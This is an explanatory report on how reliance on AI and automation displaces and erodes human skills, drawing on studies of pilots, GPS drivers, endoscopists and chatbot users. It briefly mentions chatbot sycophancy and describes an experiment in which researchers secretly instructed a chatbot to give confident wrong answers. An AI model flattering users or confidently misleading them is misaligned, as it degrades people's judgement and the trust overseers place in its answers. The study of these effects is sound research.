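# How AI Displaces Human Social and Psychological Capacities, and How This Changes as AI Improves

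## Displacement, erosion and dependence defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly draft letters, solve homework problems, recommend decisions and keep lonely people company, all things that people would otherwise do for themselves or with one another. Several fields have examined whether, and in what sense, people become less capable when machines take over such tasks. Engineers and psychologists have studied pilots who fly with autopilots, teachers have argued about the pocket calculator since it appeared, and researchers on loneliness now study chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. These fields developed separately and use words such as "reliance" and "dependence" differently, so a reader can easily mistake a finding about one thing for a finding about another.

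### How many people use AI, and for what

AI use has grown so quickly that any figure is out of date within months. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, based on evidence from before December 2025. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry.

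The use of these systems is best documented in the United States. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

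In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots at work. The polling firm Gallup, which asks about AI in general, gets a higher figure. Its *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of the year. Fewer used it habitually, with Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reporting that by August, 32% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily.

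Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company vary widely. Pew's figure is 4%, while the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence says chatbot therapy and companionship together reach at least 24% of US adults. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, from Axios, cites a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. These figures are based on different questions and age groups. In the survey Axios cites, fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. Trying a companion doesn't mean becoming attached to one, and none of these percentages measures how many people have lost anything.

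### Definitions and test cases

Displacement occurs when an AI system takes over an activity or role that a person would otherwise have carried out alone or with other people. Erosion is a lasting fall in what a person can do, or is willing to try, without the system. Dependence is being unable or unwilling to do without a system, and it becomes apparent when the person loses access to it. Reliance, which is weaker than dependence, means using a system's output or help in place of one's own effort. For example, a person can rely on a lift every day and still climb the stairs when it breaks.

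The words "would otherwise" are important in the definition of displacement. If someone asks a chatbot a question she would never have looked up or asked another person, she hasn't displaced anything.

A manager might send her staff AI-written messages that she could write herself. The AI has displaced her writing, but her skill has not yet eroded. She is not dependent on the AI either, because if it went down she would write the messages herself, a little more slowly. Her skill may fade with disuse, but researchers have to test that prediction, because it does not follow from the fact that she has stopped writing.

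A driver who cannot find the way without satellite navigation depends on it by definition. If he used to cross the city from memory and now cannot, his ability has also eroded through deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. A driver who always got lost depends on the device much as a short-sighted person depends on glasses, without having lost any skill.

Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a system did the work that would have taught it. For example, a sailor may never learn to steer by the stars because a satellite receiver always gave her position. Tests before and after ten years at sea would show no decline, because she never had the skill. Identifying what she is missing requires comparing her with the sailor she would have become, or in practice with sailors who trained without a receiver. Over a whole profession, the result can look just like erosion. As older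 navigators retire, fewer people at sea can work from the stars, though no individual has got worse. The sailor also need not be dependent on the receiver, if she can manage the passage with a compass, a chart and a coast in sight.

A shy student might rehearse small talk with a chatbot and then go to a party. If he would otherwise have spent the evening alone in his room, the chatbot has displaced no one, and he ends up with more human company than before. Practice with a chatbot does seem to carry over to conversations with people. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with Noora, a specialised chatbot, and developed empathy skills that transferred to real interactions. Noora is meant for rehearsing conversations with people, so the finding is weak evidence about chatbots that are meant to provide company themselves. The student could still become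 dependent. If a year later he refuses every invitation unless he has rehearsed for an hour, that is dependence without displacement or erosion, because he still goes out more and socialises better than he did before he had the chatbot.

Erosion on its own is possible but harder to find. A woman who draws for pleasure sees what an image generator can produce, gets discouraged and stops drawing. She never uses the generator, so it has not taken over her drawing and she does not depend on it. Years later, she draws badly and has no wish to try.

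### What goes missing, and when that is a harm

The woman with the pencils has lost the activity, the ability and the willingness to try. These losses often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The manager has given up only the activity. The driver is harder to classify because "cannot" is his own word, and he may not have tried in years. If he had to get home without his phone, he might well manage it after two wrong turns. In that case he had mostly lost the willingness, and one such evening could restore it. If he had truly lost the ability, he would need weeks of practice to regain it.

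Whether one of these losses harms a person depends on what they need the ability for. Few people today can light a fire without matches or calculate a square root by hand, and few are worse off for it.

The most obvious reason to keep a skill is to have a fallback when the device fails. A sailor whose GPS receiver loses power or signal in mid-ocean has nobody to ask, while a driver whose device fails loses half an hour. The harm from losing the skill therefore depends on how often the system fails and how bad a failure would be, and it is smaller if someone else on board has kept the skill.

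People also need abilities to judge what a system gives them. The manager can send AI drafts fairly safely because she would notice a draft that would humiliate its recipient. A successor who has never had to write such a message might not notice. This holds for some skills more than others, since many results are easier to check than to produce. A diner, for example, can tell that soup is too salty without being able to cook.

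Some abilities matter because they allow a person to learn others. A child who has never worked with fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a good calculator. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* raises a similar concern that AI toys that hold conversations may displace the human interaction that is critical to early child development. If that is right, the child would find it harder to learn from other people later on.

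Finally, people value some abilities and activities for themselves. One sailor steers by the stars because she loves doing it, and most people would say something similar about talking with their friends. Improving the machine doesn't remove this kind of reason. A receiver that never failed would remove the sailor's practical reason to learn the stars, but she could still love steering by them. Other people may also value a person doing something herself, as when the manager's staff care that she thought about them before she wrote.

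A loss can be a harm in one of these respects and still be worth accepting. The driver may have ended up with a poorer sense of direction but spent several hundred fewer hours lost.

### The International AI Safety Report and human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues address the same subject through autonomy, which they define as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They divide autonomy into two components, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, by which they mean understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

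Erosion of ability is a loss of competence in this sense, and a lost willingness to try reduces agency. Authenticity covers more than these losses, because a chatbot can change what someone wants without taking over anything that person used to do. Situational disempowerment is a related term for cases where people's beliefs, values or actions in a particular situation go wrong because of their dealings with an AI. Autonomy is a broad concept, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of it for people's dealings with AI, which makes effects hard to measure. A practical skill is easier to measure, for example by timing a driver across a city.

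Their evidence on competence includes a clinical study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours unaided after months of working with AI support. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong. They find the research on AI companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with people, while others find reduced loneliness or no measurable effect. They add that errors and sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answers they seem to want, lower the quality of the information AI systems supply.

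Bengio and colleagues also report an argument that if people's decision-making skills decline widely, people may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. They call such society-wide effects highly speculative, which seems fair since researchers do not yet have methods for detecting them. The remedies they list include periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", which monitor staff for over-reliance on AI. They acknowledge that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, and that a rule making them do without it takes away that convenience.

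### The withdrawal test and the designs around it

Testing employees without the system is a practical use of what may be called the withdrawal test, which measures unassisted performance, or how well a person does the task after the AI is removed. Scores achieved with the AI cannot replace this measurement because they can hide a loss of skill. For example, a driver who has lost his sense of direction and one who has kept it arrive at the same time when both use a navigation device.

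A poor unassisted score shows that someone needs the system for that task. To show erosion, researchers also need a score from before the system arrived, and to show never-skilling they need a comparison group that learned without it. People are clumsy for a day or two after losing a tool. Erosion persists, so a dip that disappears after a week of practice is only an adjustment. Bengio and colleagues describe telling the two apart as a central problem for policymakers. A compulsory test will also not detect a loss of willingness to try. To measure that, researchers have to let people choose whether to attempt the task and record how long they keep going.

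Much of the evidence comes from weaker designs, such as one-time surveys. These can count users and record what they believe. In the Pew survey, Americans most commonly answered that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships, but people may not notice that they have lost an ability until they have to manage without the tool. Surveys can also reveal correlations. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. The tools may have weakened those habits, or people who dislike hard thinking may use the tools more, and a single survey cannot settle which.

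A panel study measures the same people again months later, so researchers can see which change came first. If chatbot use rises before loneliness does, it is somewhat less likely that loneliness caused the chatbot use. A third factor could still have caused both, such as a divorce that leads someone to use a chatbot in March and leaves them lonely by June.

A randomised trial deals with this by randomly assigning people to use the AI or not. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including divorces, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the assignment. An experiment can also produce findings that are only correlations. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and also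 when they held a favourable view of AI. An experimenter can randomly assign the extra effort, but participants already have their attitudes when they join, so the finding about attitudes is a correlation. Most trials also last only weeks, researchers cannot randomly assign how a child grows up, and the model being tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Researchers who compare such studies usually convert the results into standardised effect sizes, because the studies measure outcomes in different units, such as exam marks or numbers of tumours. The standard form is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose two groups of students practise algebra for a month, one with a chatbot and one without, and then sit the same exam unaided. The chatbot group averages 66 marks and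 the other group 70, with a standard deviation of 10, so the effect is (66 − 70) / 10, or −0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students who practised without the chatbot scored above the chatbot group's average.

Psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels are only conventions. The same four-mark fall would be an effect of −0.2 in a class whose scores spread twice as widely. Effect size also doesn't measure how much a loss matters. A fall of 0.2 in doctors' ability to read scans means missed tumours, which is far more serious than the petrol drivers waste when their sense of direction declines by the same amount.

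## How people come to rely on automated systems

Reliance usually begins with a system that works. Suppose an accountant uses software that enters the amounts from invoices and gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. At first she checks every entry against its invoice. She has about a 60% chance of finding no errors in the first fifty (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), so checking starts to feel like wasted effort, and she cuts back to one entry in ten. The software still gets ten invoices in every thousand wrong, but she can now expect to find only one of them. If she judges the software by the errors she notices, it seems ten times more accurate than before, which gives her a reason to check even less.

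An accountant will learn of her software's errors sooner if they surface on their own, for example when an underpaid supplier complains. If an error stays hidden for months, her trust in the software can keep rising even though the software hasn't improved.

The accountant's reduced checking is complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. She would be showing automation bias if she had a £1,400 invoice in front of her and approved the software's figure of £140 anyway. Unlike complacency, automation bias does not depend on a track record, so it can occur on the first day. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart, partly because people sometimes look straight at contradictory information without taking it in. A reminder to look at the invoice would help a complacent accountant, but it would do little for one who looks and still believes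 the software.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person does something because the system wrongly advised it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers often respond to these problems by assigning a person to watch the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes, explained why this tends to disappoint. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators must then monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

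People struggle to monitor automated systems for long. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

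Bainbridge's more serious objection concerns systems that outperform the people watching them. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than an operator can, and faster. The operator therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for judging that either. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject they know nothing about is in much the same position.

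Taking over from an automated system is hard because the operator lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. An operator who has only been monitoring must act without it, and with skills that fade through disuse, as pilots' manual flying skills do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

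However, people do not always over-rely on automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She also described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. She argues mostly from plant experience and other people's studies, so she identifies the mechanisms but does not measure how often they cause harm.

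### Wrong prompts and degrees of automation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) tested whether a good but imperfect aid can leave people worse off than no aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable.

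In an experiment on a simple flight simulator, students without a computer aid did better than students with one. The aided students missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them. Both groups had the same instruments, so the aided students could have matched the others by ignoring the computer. The experiment therefore isolates the harm done by the aid itself. It is weaker evidence of how large that harm is in a real cockpit, because the participants were students and the simulator was simple.

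Automation also comes in degrees. Medical software might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. A 2014 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 18 experiments to examine what happens as a system takes on more of these steps, or more of the work within one step. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how that ranking correlated with people's performance. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, −1 means that it always went with worse performance, and 0 means that there was no consistent pattern.

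While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51, based on 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34, based on nine. People also tended to know less about the situation as automation increased (−0.29), although in six of the eleven experiments that measured this they knew as much or more. The researchers called the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

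The pattern was much stronger in experiments that compared a system that only analyses information with one that also chooses what to do. The correlations in these experiments were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. A likely explanation is that people who still choose each action have to keep track of the situation, so they are more prepared to take over. But the −0.90 comes from at most six experiments. The correlations also measure how consistently performance changed, not how much, so a small drop that appeared every time would score −1.

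Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection criteria reasonable, but they doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a fairly complex system, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones. That is a good reason to be careful about applying the numbers to a power station. The direction of the effect is easier to trust because it fits Bainbridge's account of why taking over from an automated system is hard.

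### Cognitive surrender

Unlike the aids in those experiments, chatbots will answer almost any question, and the user decides when to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do with the answers. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head.

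Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person passes part of a mental task to a tool but still oversees the result, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave consider surrender broader than automation bias because they see it as ceasing to deliberate altogether, rather than making a particular kind of error.

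The three experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one puzzle. Everyone got seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

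Participants with access to AI saw a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation. The results therefore do not depend on how good GPT-4o was at puzzles.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate, 25 points higher, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, 14.3 points lower (the abstract gives 15). The gap between accurate and faulty trials is large by the usual convention for comparing percentages (effect size 0.81). These scores include the trials on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total, so the effect on people who consulted it was probably larger.

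Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% among those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers. In Study 3, where participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

Summaries of this research give two rates for accepting wrong answers, about 80% and about 73%. The higher rate comes from Study 1, where people followed the chat 79.8% of the time when they opened it and it was wrong. Shaw stresses in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that this rate applies only when people used the chat. The lower rate, 73.2%, is the share of such trials that Shaw and Nave classed as surrender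 across all three studies, including a group with extra reasons to be careful. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%.

In Study 1, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the trials where its answer was wrong. When they opened it, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time, so they followed it on about 42% of all such trials (0.528 × 0.798).

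Even that figure does not measure how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some participants must have reached the same wrong answer themselves and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. Comparing scores avoids this problem because Shaw and Nave randomised both who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. The comparison shows that bad advice made people's answers worse, but "surrender" is still an interpretation of how they were thinking.

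### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had a 30-second limit per puzzle. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, where the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was correct and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. With correct advice, even those under the time limit did far better than people working without the chatbot and with unlimited time.

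In Study 2 alone, the time limit did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, people under time pressure both rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle on 6.2% of the relevant trials, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure.

About half of the 450 participants in Study 3 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so it isn't clear from this study which one caused the improvement. Feedback, which the accountant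 lacked, is a plausible cause because it reveals errors that users would otherwise never learn about.

With payment and feedback, accuracy on trials with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy on the unaided puzzle rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. People given payment and feedback scored about 19 points lower with wrong advice than they did unaided, compared with about 12 points lower in the control group. Each person attempted only one unaided puzzle, so the apparent widening of the gap may be noise, but there is no sign that payment and feedback removed the harm from wrong advice.

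### When deferring to a better system is rational

One objection is that people should defer to a system that is more accurate than they are. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". Deferring may also be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people, according to *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from Wharton Executive Education, at the business school where Shaw and Nave work.

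The experiment's data support the objection more strongly than the headline figures suggest. If the chatbot is right on a fraction p of the puzzles, people with access to it score 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent on average. This exceeds the unaided score of 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36. At p = 0.5, roughly the rate in the experiment, the average is about 51%, so participants as a group did better with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than with none. This is partly because the test is designed to fool unaided people, so the break-even point would be higher for tasks they are good at.

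Checking an answer is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose an accountant needs three minutes to check an entry and catches 80% of the errors when she does, and a wrong payment usually takes two hours to sort out. If a fraction e of the entries are wrong, each check saves her e × 0.8 × 120 minutes on average. This exceeds three minutes when more than one entry in 32 is wrong. For a large payment that would take 100 hours to recover, the threshold is one in 1,600.

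| Entries that are wrong | Minutes saved per check if an error costs 2 hours | Minutes saved per check if an error costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 480 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.5 |

As errors become rarer, she should stop checking ordinary payments first and large ones much later. More errors can then get through even though the software makes fewer. When 10% of entries are wrong and she checks them all, 2% of entries still go through with errors. If the software improves until only 3% are wrong, checking ordinary payments takes more time than it saves, so she stops and all 3% get through. She is still better off, because she loses an average of 3.6 minutes per invoice instead of 5.4, including the time spent checking. A rise in uncaught errors therefore doesn't prove that someone has become irrationally complacent.

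Checking can even do harm when the system is better than the checker, the situation in which Bainbridge called the checker's task impossible. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 80% of those but also replaces 1% of the correct answers with wrong ones. Review then raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.2%, made up of 0.2% that the reviewer missed and 0.99% that the reviewer introduced.

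The objection's weakest point is that its calculation assumes the user knows how often the system is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants did not know, and their confidence barely changed in response to the chatbot's errors. Shaw tells Dolan that the key issue is calibration, or knowing when the AI is actually helping. Someone who never checks cannot stay calibrated, because an accurate system can become inaccurate when its inputs change. If the accountant spot-checks one entry in twenty and a new invoice layout pushes the error rate to 10%, she will process an average of 250 invoices before she catches the first mistake, and about 25 of them will be wrong.

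A good average record also does not justify ignoring better evidence about the case at hand. The students in Skitka and colleagues' simulator knew that the instruments were always right and the computer was not. When the two disagreed, the instruments were the better guide, however accurate the computer usually was. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater because it cancels a reason for believing something. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses this idea. The rational-deference objection can therefore excuse a good deal of complacency, since checking the instruments takes time, but not automation bias in someone who has already seen a reading they know to be correct.

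### Habits of delegation

Reliance on a chatbot can grow over months, much longer than the minutes that experiments with puzzles last. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly what dependence on AI meant to them. Participants described three things that contribute to dependence: using a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save time, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional matters to it. One participant could not start projects without brainstorming with AI. Another, a programmer, had gone from writing code to reviewing it, and felt pressure to move faster that made hours of unaided work seem not worth the time.

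Unlike the accountant, who still knew what she was checking for, some of the young adults in these accounts no longer made an attempt of their own to compare with the answer. Success encouraged this, as when students reported better grades after handing their schoolwork to a chatbot. In Dolan's article, Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their critical thinking form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. This guards well against uncritical acceptance, but it takes up much of the time that many of these users turned to a chatbot to save.

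Of the 290 participants, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. They typically used chatbots several times a day, rather than several times a week like the others, but their sessions were not reliably longer. On average, they disagreed with statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires miss what young adults mean by "dependent". Alternatively, many of these people may rely heavily on chatbots, and worry about it, but be able to do without them. The study could not settle this because it did not take the chatbots away.

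People also differ widely in how much they delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates carry out 16 tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group worked by hand, another could also ask an AI assistant to do the tasks, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how often they used the assistant, with some using it a lot across the tasks and others hardly at all. Telling students to use it as much as possible raised average use only modestly.

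The riskiness of the task had no reliable effect on how often students messaged the assistant. They sent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, the hardest kind of action to undo, and 0.25 per update. Someone weighing risks against benefits would take more care where mistakes are more serious, which could have meant delegating deletions less. But the students may have checked deletions more closely after delegating them, and a count of messages would not show this.

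Dizon and colleagues suggest that the differences between people reflect a stable tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust and observed each student in only one session. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were better at resisting wrong answers. These are correlations, and heavy use may be part of the reason people trust AI. If the differences are stable, an average effect will understate the risk for the people who delegate most, who also tend to be the least likely to notice an error.

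## Losing a skill one already has

People who hand a task to a machine usually stop practising it. To show that this has deskilled someone, researchers have to establish that she could once do the task, now does it worse without the system, and got worse for lack of practice. A doctor who searches a scan carelessly because she expects software to catch what she misses will also perform worse, but her problem is complacency. She needs a reason to look harder, while a deskilled doctor needs retraining.

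### What fades, and how fast

Researchers usually study disuse by training people and testing them after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested immediately after training had lost almost nothing (effect size −0.01), while those who went more than a year without practice had lost 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a break does worse than about 92% of freshly trained people.

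A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills with a physical component. It estimated that without practice, people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Accuracy may therefore decline sooner than speed.

Arthur and colleagues found that people lose skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones. Earlier research they reviewed suggested that people retain continuous activities, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences of separate steps, such as preflight checks. The best protection appears to be overlearning, which means practising well after first getting something right.

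Most of these results come from laboratories, where people learned a task and then stopped practicing it completely. A professional with decades of experience who uses AI for part of the work should lose skill more slowly. Some people do stop using a skill completely at work, though. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

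### Airline pilots

Bainbridge warned that pilots' manual skills fade with disuse, but some of those skills last much better than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

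Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. Pilots are supposed to keep track of what the computers do, which might preserve their mental skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this with 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they practised even sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off.

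The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, pilots without either aid missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They went off course once in 48 assignments.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Fifteen could tune in a radio beacon and fifteen could fly to it, so they remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point where a pilot who hasn't been able to land must break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

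Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed it off their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters.

These withdrawal tests had no "before" score and no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation, so they had probably lost some skill, but the experiment can't show how much. The evidence that they lost skill at diagnosing instrument failures is weaker, because some of them may never have been good at it.

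About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they use the time automation frees to follow the flight. The correlation could also arise because easily distracted people make more errors even when their skills are intact.

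### Drivers and satellite navigation

Unlike pilots, drivers have no duty to monitor their navigation device. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal on virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. A person can solve such a maze by using spatial memory to learn where things lie in relation to one another, or by memorising responses such as "turn left at the pyramids". In one maze, the researchers then regrouped the paths so that memorised turns would mislead people and only knowledge of the layout would help.

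Drivers who had used GPS for more hours over their lifetimes did slightly worse on the first test of this kind (correlation −0.22). In the other maze, they drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of maze performance, and only nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. Heavy GPS users also learned the mazes about as quickly as the others, so the difference may partly reflect how they chose to solve the mazes.

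Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime had declined more on one of the layout tests (a correlation of −0.68). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.91 and −0.10.

The study is suggestive, but it does not show that GPS caused the decline, because people with poor spatial memory may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But those ratings were a poor guide to ability. They did not predict performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on a layout test. People could therefore rely on GPS because of a weak spatial memory and still think their sense of direction was fine.

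### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI itself causes deskilling is the clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

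In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the software (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors in a hurry may miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took.

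The mix of patients changed too. More were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are rarer in younger people. Adjusting for sex and age group barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust fully for why patients needed the examination, because the records gave no reason for more than a third of the patients.

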